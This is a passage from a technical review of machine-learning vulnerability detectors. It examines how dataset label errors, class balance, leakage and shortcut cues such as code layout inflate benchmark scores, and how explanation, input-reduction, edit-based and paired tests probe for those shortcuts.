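Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these defects. They merged the security commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, but left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They then stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from the code and removed duplicates.

They kept a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the commit changed or if the National Vulnerability Database's description identified it. The description had to name the function, or name its file when the commit changed no other function there. In their audit, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The rules favour vulnerabilities with small, simple fixes, and these may be easier or harder to detect than others.

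The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. The oldest 80% are for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit stay in the same portion.

The best-known result concerns StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on BigVul, it had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test set but only 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Retraining on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score to 18.05%. Four other models followed the same pattern, with F1 scores of 63% to 67% on BigVul and 2% to 6% on PrimeVul, rising to 20% to 21% on PrimeVul after retraining. All of these models are now old, so the scores are still useful for comparing the two datasets but not for judging what current language models can do.

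StarCoder2's F1 score of 3.09% is lower than the 5.2% it would get by flagging every function in PrimeVul's test portion. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged very few functions, about 12 of the 695 vulnerable ones and about 71 that were not vulnerable.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the shortage of vulnerable training examples caused the poor performance on PrimeVul. They trained another model, UniXcoder, with errors on vulnerable functions weighted up to 40 times as heavily as other errors. Its F1 rose from 21% to 26%, but when they set its threshold to allow at most 0.5% false positives, it still missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions. The shortage therefore explains little of the poor performance.

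### Real-Vul: testing on whole codebases

Chakraborty and colleagues changed the safe class instead. For their dataset Real-Vul, they took the vulnerable functions of ten BigVul projects and added all the other functions in those projects. The test portion has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others. LineVul, trained on BigVul, had 96% precision and 84% recall on BigVul's own test portion. On Real-Vul, its precision fell to 1% while its recall rose to 90%.

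The recall is probably overstated, because Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul and LineVul had very likely seen many of them in training. The false alarms are more informative, as LineVul raised 114,629, or about one for every eight ordinary functions.

Chakraborty and colleagues suspected that LineVul was matching particular tokens. They used LIME, which estimates how much each token influences a prediction, to list the tokens that pushed LineVul towards "vulnerable". These tokens were about as common in false positives as in true positives (p = 0.13). This fits their suspicion, but a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no difference.

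They also retrained LineVul on Real-Vul. When trained on the natural proportions of vulnerable and safe functions, it found essentially no vulnerable ones, since a model can keep its training error low by calling everything safe. When trained on equal numbers of each, it reached a recall of 99% and a precision of 11%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1%. This is surprisingly good, and a new artefact may partly explain it. The vulnerable functions come from project versions spread over many years, while the safe functions in each portion come from one recent snapshot per project, so a model could partly separate the classes by recognising older code.

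### BenchVul and TitanVul

Li, Bui and colleagues built a separate test set, BenchVul, with 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 repairs for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 275 pairs to be correct. UniXcoder, trained on BigVul, had an accuracy of 0.776 on BigVul's own test data and 0.519 on BenchVul, where guessing gives 0.5. It flagged about 89% of BenchVul's functions as vulnerable.

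Each test has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so class balance cannot explain this drop. BenchVul covers more programming languages than BigVul, which is almost all C and C++, but accuracy was still only 0.552 on BenchVul's C and C++ functions alone.

Croft and colleagues estimated that only 54% of BigVul's vulnerable labels are correct. If so, a detector that judged every function correctly would score about 0.77 on balanced BigVul data. UniXcoder matched that with its original score of 0.776 but performed close to chance on cleaner data, so it must have been predicting many of BigVul's labels from something other than the presence of a flaw.

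The same team made a training set, TitanVul, by merging seven public datasets and using language models to discard changes that did not fix a vulnerability or could not be understood without seeing other functions. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul scored 0.584 on TitanVul's own test data and 0.767 on BenchVul. Training on all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed but without this filtering, gave 0.647 on BenchVul. Better labels seem to help more than additional data. However, BenchVul draws on the same seven datasets and went through a similar filter, so it is an easier test for models trained on TitanVul than for models trained on BigVul.

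Synthetic code can also introduce artefacts. Where BenchVul lacked real examples, the researchers had one language model write vulnerable functions and their repairs, and another check them. Adding similar generated code to TitanVul raised accuracy on BenchVul to 0.874. Some of that gain may come from learning patterns in the generator's output, as with Juliet. For example, the researchers told the model to explain each repair in a comment, and these comments would mark the safe version unless removed.

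### VentiVul: recent flaws in Linux and Chromium

Lu and Lagaisse tested whether detectors trained on the older datasets could find new vulnerabilities. Their test set, VentiVul, covers 200 CVEs disclosed from May 2025 onwards, half in Linux and half in Chromium. It has 13,326 functions, including 263 vulnerable ones and their repaired versions. They trained LineVul and the graph network ReVeal on each of four datasets and ran all eight detectors on VentiVul without retraining.

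The F1 scores ranged from 3.5% to 8.7%, while flagging everything would give 3.9%. LineVul trained on Devign had a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%, so it flagged nearly everything. LineVul trained on BigVul fell from an F1 of 91% on BigVul to 6.9%. The best of the eight correctly classified both the vulnerable and the repaired version in only 5.3% of pairs.

The results for Chromium and Linux suggest that LineVul uses a project-related cue. When trained on BigVul, it flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium CVEs and for none of the Linux CVEs. When Lu and Lagaisse trained it on ICVul instead, the figures were 50% for Chromium and 96% for Linux. A large share of BigVul's vulnerable labels come from Chromium, which could explain a tendency to flag Chromium code. That tendency cannot fully explain the results, however, because the BigVul-trained detector flagged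 63% of the vulnerable Chromium functions and at most a third of the other Chromium functions. It was therefore also responding to something that varies within the project.

Lu and Lagaisse also prompted four open-weight language models without training them on any of these datasets. The models had between 16 and 32 billion parameters and predate May 2025, so they are weak by current standards. With unusable answers counted as errors, none had an F1 above 5.4%. A shortcut learned by fine-tuning on BigVul or Devign cannot explain their low scores. Some of the difficulty must come from the task itself or from the limits of models of that generation.

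### Separating the causes

Each of these tests changed several things at once, but the effect of class balance can be calculated because recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how common vulnerable functions are. The fourth column below shows the score a BigVul-trained detector would get on the new test if it kept both rates from its BigVul test. The calculation assumes 5.8% of the functions in BigVul's test data are labelled vulnerable, except in the BenchVul comparison, where both tests are balanced.

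| New test and detector | Measure | Score on BigVul | Expected from class balance alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul, StarCoder2 | F1 | 68% | 56% | 3% |
| Real-Vul, LineVul | Precision | 96% | 32% | 1% |
| BenchVul, UniXcoder | Accuracy | 78% | 78% | 52% |
| VentiVul, LineVul | F1 | 91% | 89% | 7% |

Class balance accounts for about two thirds of the lost precision on Real-Vul. The rest comes from a false positive rate that rose from about 0.2% to about 12%. In the other three tests, class balance explains little or nothing.

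Leakage is harder to quantify. Near copies made no difference to LineVul's score on BigVul, but Croft and colleagues did not separately remove functions that came from the same commit. A detector could still have benefited if some functions from a commit were in the training set and others were in the test set.

Detectors trained on BigVul learn its labelling errors, then score higher for repeating them on BigVul's test data. Repeating those errors raises scores much less on PrimeVul and BenchVul, so part of the drop on those datasets occurs because the BigVul score was inflated. No study reports how large that part is.

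Shortcuts are the most plausible explanation for much of what remains. Real flaws cannot account for the high scores on BigVul because so many of its labels are wrong, and near copies cannot because removing them does not change the scores. StarCoder2 flags almost nothing on PrimeVul, while LineVul flags far too much on Real-Vul and VentiVul. The detectors' predictions may depend on how each test set was collected, but using different models and testing them on unfamiliar code could produce the same contrast.

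Lu and Lagaisse say that their experiments cannot isolate any single factor, and neither can the other comparisons between datasets. Measuring how much shortcuts contribute would require changing one suspected cue while keeping the flaw, the label and the rest of the code the same.

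## How to test whether a detector relies on a shortcut

Researchers test for shortcuts in five main ways. They look at which lines drove a prediction, delete code until the verdict changes, make edits that should not affect the verdict, remove only the flaw, or compare the detector's verdicts on a vulnerable function and its repaired version. These tests all examine a particular detector, whereas the word-count classifier of Risse and colleagues only shows how easily a dataset can be classified from word counts.

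### Explanations: which lines drove the prediction?

Explanation methods, such as the relevance scores that Arp and colleagues computed for VulDeePecker, can show whether the tokens that drove a prediction are part of the flaw. Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022), in *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*, proposed a systematic way to use explanations across a whole dataset instead of one example at a time. They applied it to a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign and concluded that spurious correlations consistently influenced its decisions. Someone still has to review the output and decide which tokens are irrelevant.

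The Detection Alignment measure (DA), from *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, replaces that judgement with a calculation. It adds up the relevance of the tokens on each line and rescales the totals, so that every line l has a relevance r(l) between 0 and 1. It then divides the overlap between the relevant lines and the flawed lines by their union. If G is the set of flawed lines, this works out as

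DA = [Σ r(l) over lines in G] / [|G| + Σ r(l) over lines not in G].

A perfect alignment score is 1, and a vulnerable function that the detector misses scores 0. On BigVul's test set, LineVul had an F1 of 0.91 but an average alignment of only 0.085 to 0.121, depending on the explanation method. A CodeBERT detector with an F1 of 0.40 had almost the same alignment, 0.094 to 0.124. LineVul's focus on the flawed lines was therefore no better despite its much higher F1, as expected if its advantage came from a shortcut.

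The low scores are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they appear. If an explanation gave full relevance to every line of a ten-line function with one flawed line, the alignment would be 0.10, and the study reports no such baseline. Sound reasoning can also lower a detector's score. In `greet`, the detector would have to compare the 24-byte buffer with the unlimited copy, but the repair changes only the copy, so full relevance on both lines would score 0.5. About 40% of the vulnerable test functions exceeded the models' input limit, so the models may never have received the flawed line in those functions. Roughly half of BigVul's vulnerable labels are also wrong, so many of the functions have no flawed line to find.

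*UntrustVul* (2025) uses a more forgiving rule for deciding which alarms to distrust. It treats a highlighted line as irrelevant only if the line is unlikely to be vulnerable itself and does not affect another line that might be. The buffer declaration in `greet` would count as relevant because the copy depends on it.

A harder problem is that the scores may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. In *Broken Promises* (AISec workshop, 2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer CodeT5+ on three versions of BigVul: the original code, the same code in a uniform format, and code already split into tokens. On the original test functions, the three models had balanced accuracies of 95%, 83% and 60% respectively, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable functions classified correctly and the share of safe ones. Yet when the researchers ranked lines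 by the attention scores in each model's first layer, the top line was flawed in exactly 38.67% of cases for all three, compared with 26.86% for random ordering. The models had clearly learned different rules, so these attention scores probably reflect their shared pre-training and not what they learned from BigVul.

One way to check an explanation method is to try it on a model with a known shortcut. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built such a model by planting a spurious correlation, and found that a modified version of integrated gradients was more faithful to the model than the standard version, which is one of the methods behind the alignment scores above. An explanation that assigns high relevance to code unrelated to the vulnerability is therefore a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming it requires changing the code.

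### Input reduction: does the flaw survive?

*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that starts with functions a detector has correctly flagged as vulnerable. The researchers deleted as much code as they could from each function without changing the detector's verdict, then checked whether the vulnerability was still there.

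The deletion follows delta debugging, a method programmers use to find the part of a file that makes a program crash. It splits the function's tokens into chunks and tests versions of the function that keep only some of them. It accepts a shorter version if the code still compiles, the detector still flags it, and it contains either the original flaw or none at all, so that the deletions do not introduce new flaws. When it cannot remove any chunk, it tries smaller ones, and it stops when it cannot remove even a single token. Infer, a static analysis tool, then checks the remaining code for the original flaw.

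Suneja and colleagues call the resulting measure signal-aware recall. It has the same denominator as ordinary recall but counts only the true positives whose reduced code still contains the flaw. A detector that flags everything would score close to zero, because it would keep flagging the code even after the flaw was deleted.

They tested a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network on three datasets, including s-bAbI, which contains generated programs with buffer overflows, and D2A, which contains functions from GitHub projects. The last column below is signal-aware recall divided by recall.

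| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Detected flaws that survived reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95–100% | 58–63% | 61–63% |
| Juliet | 99–100% | 76–77% | 77% |
| GitHub | 55–70% | 46–61% | 84–87% |

For more than a third of the functions they had flagged on s-bAbI, the detectors still reported a flaw after it was gone. The functions that kept their flaw also overlapped by 91% across the three networks. This suggests that the networks learned cues that are common in the dataset, although some overlap would arise anyway because the method deletes code in a similar order each time.

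The better result on GitHub code does not show that the detectors identified real flaws, because their accuracy there was only 57% to 60%, and the labels were based on warnings from Infer, the same tool that checked whether the flaw had survived.

In one of the Juliet examples, the function copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. Reduction kept both buffers but emptied the copying loop, so nothing could overflow. The convolutional network still flagged the reduced function. This shows that the network did not need the faulty statement, but it does not identify the cue the network used. That cue may have been the mismatch between the two buffer sizes, which is real evidence of a flaw in the original function.

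Suneja and colleagues describe signal-aware recall as an upper bound. The method stops when it cannot remove another token, even if a different set of deletions would have removed the flaw and kept the alarm. It also failed to shorten 534 of the 3,775 Juliet functions that the convolutional network had flagged, mostly because they needed Windows files missing from the test machine. These functions still contain their flaws, so they presumably raise the network's signal-aware recall.

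But the measure could also be too harsh. An endless loop with an empty body compiles, but it is unlike most code in the training data, so a detector's verdict on it may be a poor guide to how the detector handles ordinary functions.

### Edits that should not matter

A semantics-preserving change avoids deleting anything important. Take this code from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), slightly shortened from an example in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*:

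```c
int *data = (int *)ALLOCA(10);
int source[10] = {0};
memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));
printIntLine(data[0]);
```

The first line reserves 10 bytes. The third copies ten integers, which take 40 bytes on most machines, so the copy overflows. Renaming `data`, changing the indentation or adding `printf("");` at the top does not affect the overflow. Neither does adding `if (0 == 1) return;`, because the condition is never true. If one of these edits changes a detector's verdict, the verdict depended on something other than the flaw.

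Imgrund and colleagues made edits of this kind to BigVul's test functions. They used an automatic tool to reformat the code in four common styles. In a stronger version, they also removed the comments and gave the variables random names. In the strongest version, which they call obfuscation, they also added useless statements and functions and wrote numbers in unusual ways. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing.

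| Test code | LineVul | CodeT5+ | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 95% | 64% |
| Reformatted | 58–59% | 59% | 63–64% |
| Reformatted, comments removed, variables renamed | 50% | 51% | 62% |
| Obfuscated | 52% | 54% | 51% |

Changing only the layout lowered the two transformers' scores by about 35 points. ReVeal's score hardly changed, because it uses a graph of the code that omits line breaks and indentation.

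Part of the drop in accuracy could occur because the formatted code is unfamiliar, not because a shortcut is gone. Retraining the detector on formatted code separates the two causes. When Imgrund and colleagues did this with LineVul, its accuracy on formatted test code was about 68%. Retraining therefore recovered about 10 of the 35 points, and the other 25 came from information present only in the original layout. Oddly, the retrained model did better on the original test code (84%) than on the formatted code, so layout may still have influenced it.

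The layout cue seems to be specific to BigVul. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found that extra white space reduced the accuracy of six transformer detectors by less than one point on average when they were trained and tested on Devign. One of the six was CodeBERT, which LineVul is built on. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* trained LineVul on SARD and found that new indentation reduced its precision by only 0.4 points. How much the same kind of model relies on layout can therefore depend heavily on the dataset it was trained on.

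Risse and Böhme made eleven different edits to the test functions, including renaming a function, reordering its parameters, adding comments and adding code that never runs. On average, the edits lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 points, from 65.7% to 63.2%. Labelling every function safe would score about 54%, so the edits removed about a fifth of the detectors' advantage over that baseline. Renaming made little difference, but adding an extra function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector.

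Risse and Böhme found that making these edits to the training data helped only when the detectors were tested on the same edit. In that case, the detectors recovered 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker's dataset. When the training and test edits differed, the average loss on Devign grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points, and the loss in F1 on VulDeePecker's dataset grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points. A detector trained on functions with extra comments, for example, may learn to ignore comments but remain just as sensitive to the order of the parameters.

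Training on a random mixture of edits worked somewhat better, recovering part of the lost performance on an edit that was not in the mixture, possibly because some of the edits resemble each other. The edits used to test a detector should therefore differ in kind from any used to train it. Otherwise the detector may pass because it has learned to ignore those particular edits.

The edited code must also look like code that people write. Risse and Böhme checked this with a simple statistical model of which token tends to follow which. Of their edits, only renaming parameters made the code less predictable under that model. The check is weak because it considers only neighbouring tokens. A pointless helper function can pass it even if no programmer would write one.

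Imgrund and colleagues instead gave more weight to the edited versions to which a language model assigned higher probability. The weighted average for LineVul was 59%, a relative drop of 37% from its original score, and ReVeal's was 64%. They call this average "causal accuracy", but the name overstates what it measures, because the average covers only the cues they edited. ReVeal's score hardly changed under this measure, yet obfuscation reduced it almost to chance.

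The results for obfuscated code are also weaker evidence than those for reformatted code, because the obfuscation produced invalid C in at least one example. In that example, LineVul correctly flagged a function from PHP's source code but assigned the most relevance to a harmless line that fills a small table with zeros. After the researchers changed the layout and the numbers, LineVul classified the function as safe. The edited version writes zero as `0o0`, which was not valid C at the time, so the classification may have changed because the code was malformed.

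### From an artefact to a changed verdict

The best evidence for a particular shortcut comes from SARD, where *Are We Learning the Right Features?* found 326 files whose repaired code contains a condition that is never true, such as `if (5 != 5)`. If a detector has learned that such conditions are a sign of safe code, adding one to a vulnerable function should make the detector miss the flaw.

The researchers added `if (0 == 1) return;` to the start of each function and tested three graph-based detectors. Recall fell by 29 points for DeepWukong and 21 points for ReVeal. DeepDFA was unaffected because it only tracks how data moves through a function, and the added condition involves no data. The edit matches the artefact and the effect is in the expected direction, which most studies of shortcuts do not show.

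The shortcut explanation is more convincing for DeepWukong than for ReVeal. Adding an empty `printf` lowered DeepWukong's recall by less than one point, so DeepWukong responded specifically to the added condition. The same edit lowered ReVeal's recall by 18 points, almost as much as the condition did, even though an empty `printf` has nothing to do with SARD's repairs. Both edits also affected ReVeal in a similar way on code from FFmpeg and QEMU, so it may be sensitive to any extra statement.

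### Edits that remove the flaw

A detector that flags everything would pass every test based on harmless edits, since its verdict never changes. To catch such detectors, the same study also made small edits that remove the flaw. The table shows both types of edit on the example above, along with two edits that change the sizes but keep the flaw.

| Edit | What the copy does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
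| None | writes 40 bytes into 10 | vulnerable |
| Add `if (0 == 1) return;` | writes 40 bytes into 10 | vulnerable |
| Reserve 9 bytes | writes 40 bytes into 9 | vulnerable |
| Copy one more byte | writes 41 bytes into 10 | vulnerable |
| Reserve `10 * sizeof(int)` bytes | writes 40 bytes into 40 | safe |
| Copy only 10 bytes | writes 10 bytes into 10 | safe |

A detector that bases its verdict on the overflow itself would change that verdict only for the last two edits. Copying 10 bytes prevents the overflow, although a programmer would not choose this repair because it cuts the third integer in half.

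The study automated such edits for ten types of flaw in 6,525 SARD files. For each type, a rule identifies the flaw, such as a copy that writes more bytes than the buffer holds, in a graph of the program. The software then changes the sizes so that the rule either still applies or no longer does. The researchers checked a sample of 363 files by hand to verify that the edits had the intended effect.

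They trained five detectors on SARD: the three graph-based ones, LineVul, and the token-based SySeVR. Only about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed a verdict, but about 84% of the edits that removed it did not change the "vulnerable" verdict. For the type of flaw in the example, DeepWukong changed its verdict after 32% of the flaw-removing edits, and the other four detectors never did. LineVul never changed its verdict after a flaw-removing edit for any of the ten types of flaw.

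These results show that the verdicts mostly did not depend on whether the flaw was there, but not what they depended on instead, which may have been names. Flawed functions in Juliet can have names such as `bad`, as in the example from Suneja and colleagues, and changing a buffer size does not change the name. When the researchers replaced the names in the code, LineVul's precision fell by 68 points while its recall barely changed. It had apparently been using names to recognise safe functions, and began to flag them when the names were gone. Risse and Böhme had removed such giveaway words from VulDeePecker's dataset before training.

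In other cases, the detector may lack the information it needs, like the rebuilt VulDeePecker, which replaces numbers with generic tokens.

SySeVR, by contrast, changed its verdict every time the edit removed a call to a risky input function, but never when the edit corrected the buffer size in code like the example. It seems to respond to the presence of certain calls, whether or not they are used safely, much like a rule that flags every `strcpy`. The researchers' average of 84% does not show these differences. It also comes from detectors trained and tested on SARD, so the figure for detectors trained on real code could be quite different.

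### Paired tests: the flaw against its repair

Rules that automatically remove flaws from real code are difficult to write, so researchers can use the developers' own repairs instead. In a paired test, the detector judges the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function separately, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
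| Both right | flagged | cleared | the detector responds to the flaw, or to a cue that the repair changed |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | it relies on something the two versions share |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | it misses the flaw |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | something in the repair looks suspicious to it |

Accuracy conceals most of this. A pair in which both verdicts are right adds two correct answers, a reversed pair adds none, and each of the other outcomes adds one. If a is the share of pairs with both right and d is the share reversed,

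accuracy = 1/2 + (a − d)/2.

If each pair contains one vulnerable function and one safe one, a detector that flags everything, clears everything or guesses by coin flip will score 50% on average. The share of pairs in which both functions are classified correctly is more informative, but it needs its own baseline. A detector that flags functions at random with probability p gets both right in p(1 − p) of pairs on average, which can be as high as 25%.

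Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 13,100 pairs, by matching the vulnerable functions in Devign with their repaired versions from the projects' histories. They trained the same six transformers on ordinary Devign data. Average accuracy was 65.7% on Devign's own test set but 43.4% on the pairs. Accuracy on the pairs ranged from 29.4% for CodeBERT to 52.7% for VulBERTa.

Scores this far below 50% mean the detectors must have been distinguishing many vulnerable functions from their repairs, but getting them the wrong way round. By the formula above, reversed pairs outnumbered correct ones by 13 percentage points on average, and by 41 points for CodeBERT. This does not fit the paper's conclusion that the detectors cannot distinguish the two versions.

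One possible reason is a length shortcut, which would score a longer repaired function as more vulnerable than the original. Another is that developers often fix the same function more than once, so the repaired version from one commit can be nearly identical to the vulnerable version from a later commit, which may be in the training data. The study tests neither explanation. Its exact figures also need some caution, because the accuracies it reports do not match those calculated from its false positive rates and recall for the pairs.

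Wrong labels make the pairs harder to interpret. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of Devign's vulnerable functions and found a flaw in 68, no flaw in 23, and could not decide on the other 9. If a function never had a flaw, a perfect detector would label both versions safe and score 50% on that pair. If 68% of the labels were correct, its accuracy across all pairs would be 84%. If only 24% were correct, as in the stricter audit by Ding and colleagues, it would be 62%. Wrong labels can therefore explain a mediocre score on the pairs, but not one well below 50%.

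Training the six detectors on pairs of flawed and repaired functions raised their average score on the paired test slightly, to 59.8%. On ordinary Devign data, they averaged only 55.9%, down from 65.7% after ordinary training. They may have learned something about flaws, but they may also have learned what repairs look like. Many repairs add a check, such as a length test or an early exit if a pointer is null. A detector could therefore do better than chance by labelling functions with many such checks as safe, without working out whether the checks are needed or correct.

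A detector can also use length as a shortcut, but how much this helps depends on how the test is scored. If the detector must decide which of two versions is vulnerable, choosing the shorter one is right whenever the repair adds code. If it judges each version separately, a rule based on length alone gets both right only when its cut-off falls between the two lengths. For functions spread evenly between 10 and 210 lines, with repairs that add two lines, this would happen in about 1% of pairs. A rule that counts checks is limited in a similar way, but less severely, because most functions contain far fewer checks than lines.

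A good result on a paired test is therefore convincing only if simple rules do badly on the same pairs. The two most useful comparisons would be a classifier that uses only the length of a function and one that uses only the number of checks in it. Risse and Böhme report neither, so it is unclear how much of the 59.8% reflects an ability to recognise flaws.

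## Can a single function be judged vulnerable at all?

A paired test assumes that the difference between two versions of a function is enough to tell which one is vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse and colleagues argue that a function's own code is rarely enough, which makes high scores on the task suspicious. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most published detectors receive one function and nothing else.
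2. For more than 90% of the functions studied, vulnerable and safe alike, the right answer depends on code outside the function.
3. Detectors nevertheless score well on the standard datasets.
4. The scores must therefore come, at least partly, from something other than the flaw.

Their survey of 81 papers leaves little doubt that single-function detectors dominate the research. The rest of the argument needs more care.

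### A division that crashes only for some callers

Their main example is CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models. The code below is a simplified version of the flawed function, which prepares to cut a block of data into `num_splits` equal parts:

```c
int ResizeOutputTensors(Tensor *data, int num_splits) {
    int length = axis_length(data);
    if (length % num_splits != 0)
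        return ERROR;
    int part = length / num_splits;
    // ... resize each output to this length
}
```

The `if` line uses `%` to check that the data divides evenly, and computing that remainder involves a division. If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes on the line meant to validate the input.

The function's code does not show whether `num_splits` can be zero. If every caller rejected zero first, the crash could not happen and the function would be safe as written. *CVE-2021-29599 Detail* (2021), the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for the flaw, explains that an attacker can craft a model that sets `num_splits` to zero. A detector that receives only the function lacks this information, which decides whether the function is vulnerable.

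### How often the answer lies outside the function

To find out how common such cases are, Risse and colleagues drew 100 random functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently read each function along with the commit that fixed it and any CVE report, allowing up to 15 minutes per function. The work took more than 150 hours.

The researchers first decided whether each function was really the source of a vulnerability. They found that 151 were, with 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. The figures for BigVul and Devign fall between those of the two earlier audits. The researchers then asked whether anyone could identify the flaw from the function's code alone, and concluded that nobody could for any of the 151.

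In 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, the missing information was in a function that the code calls. In another 40% to 47%, it was in the arguments that callers pass, as with `num_splits`. The remaining cases depended on global variables, macros, type definitions or the machine running the program.

They also took 30 functions labelled safe from each of the three datasets and, for each function, tried to invent a surrounding program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90.

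None of the 151 functions was decidable on its own. If more than about 2% of such functions were, a random sample of this size would probably include at least one. The two researchers gave the same answer 98% of the time. They also report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.96. That value cannot describe these 151 functions alone, because kappa is never above zero when all the agreed answers are the same. It would fit if the calculation included the functions they had already ruled out.

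However, their standard is very strict. When the missing check could have gone in either the function or its caller, they counted the function as vulnerable. This includes many functions that don't check their arguments, which by definition depend on their callers. For a safe function, they only had to imagine one reasonable caller that would make it vulnerable. A C function that takes a pointer will often crash if it receives a bad one, so the 82 successes show that a function can rarely be proved safe from its text alone, but not how often an experienced reader would misjudge it.

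Looser standards give different figures. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the text of 138 vulnerable functions and a summary of each confirmed defect. The model judged that 99 of them (71.7%) required evidence from outside the function, most often from inside a function that the code calls. That leaves 28% decidable from the text alone, although knowing the defect in advance may have made it look more obvious than it was. In *SecVulEval* (2025), researchers checked 100 functions by hand and found relevant outside context for all but four. But they counted any external symbol connected with the vulnerable statements, whether or not it was needed for a verdict.

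### Certainty and prediction are different problems

Even if every function depended on its context, it would not follow that high scores are illegitimate. Let V(f, c) be 1 if function f makes a program vulnerable in context c, and 0 otherwise. Risse and colleagues show that for nearly every f they examined, some contexts give 1 and others give 0, so no rule that uses only f can always be right. A detector doesn't have to be always right to score well, though. The best it can do is estimate

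P(V = 1 | f) = Σ P(c | f) · V(f, c), summed over all contexts c,

which is the chance that a function with this text sits in a context that makes it vulnerable.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 functions divide by an unchecked argument, and that 80 of those 100 are vulnerable because a caller can pass zero. Of the other 900 functions, nine are vulnerable for reasons not visible in their text. A detector that flags every unchecked division, without examining callers or using any artefact, gets 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 9 false negatives, for an F1 of 85%.

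These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Nobody seems to have measured how well security experts do when they see only the function. Without that measurement, we can't conclude that the scores come from something else just because the function is not enough. Risse and colleagues looked for separate evidence of this in a second experiment.

### Word counts against the baseline

They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its only input was how often each word occurred in a function. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 score with three reference points. The always-flag baseline is calculated from the class proportions in the full datasets.

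| Dataset | Always-flag F1 | Word counts | Leading detector | Perfect knowledge of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 64.8% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 64% |
| BigVul | 8.6% | 86% | 96.5% | 56% |
| DiverseVul | 10.2% | 11.1% | 48.3% | 79% |

The last column is calculated from the audit above. If a share r of the vulnerable labels and all of the safe labels are correct, a detector that flags exactly the real flaws has a precision of 100% and a recall of r against the dataset's labels, which gives an F1 of 2r / (1 + r).

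The F1 of 62.2% on Devign is no evidence that word counts predict the labels, because calling every function vulnerable scores slightly higher. F1 is a poor measure on this dataset because nearly half of the functions are labelled vulnerable.

Accuracy is more informative than F1. The word-count classifier reached 63.2%, compared with 52.1% for calling every function safe and 67.6% for the leading detector. It therefore achieved about 70% of the leading detector's improvement over calling every function safe. Together, the accuracy and F1 imply that the classifier flagged about 63% of the functions labelled vulnerable and 37% of those labelled safe. The Devign result therefore supports the argument only modestly, and the F1 that Risse and colleagues emphasise is the wrong measure to cite for it.

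BigVul provides much stronger support. An F1 of 86% is ten times the baseline and far above the 56% that a detector with perfect knowledge of the flaws would score. Croft and colleagues' higher estimate, that 54% of BigVul's vulnerable labels are right, raises that figure only to 70%. Both the word counter and the leading detector score above 70%, so the wrong labels alone undermine the BigVul scores, whether or not functions can be judged in isolation.

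The experiment does not identify which words carried the signal. It could be a function's length, since word counts add up to it, or its layout. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce LineVul on BigVul, with an F1 of 27% instead of the published 91%. To find the cause, the researchers applied their preprocessing steps to LineVul's original data and retrained. Removing blank lines or comments made little difference, but trimming the spaces at the start and end of each line reduced LineVul's F1 from 90% to 40% and UniXcoder's from 86% to 26%.

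These results are hard to reconcile with the word-count experiment. LineVul still received the words after trimming, yet it scored less than half as high as a classifier that supposedly used only words. Perhaps the word counter split the text in a way that preserved traces of layout, or perhaps LineVul failed to learn something that is easy to learn from word counts. Repeating the word-count experiment on trimmed code would help decide between these explanations.

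Word counts may capture some legitimate evidence, since calls such as `memcpy` are a real but weak sign of risk. A good score achieved without code structure shows that a detector can do well without analysing the flaw, but some of the words it used may still be relevant.

### The DiverseVul exception

On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier's F1 was less than a point above the baseline, while the leading detector, a small version of the transformer CodeT5, reached 48.3%. Word counts explain almost none of that score, and it is well below the 79% ceiling, so based on the table, CodeT5 could be detecting real flaws. Risse and colleagues suggest that the dataset may contain fewer features to exploit, but note that this is not proof.

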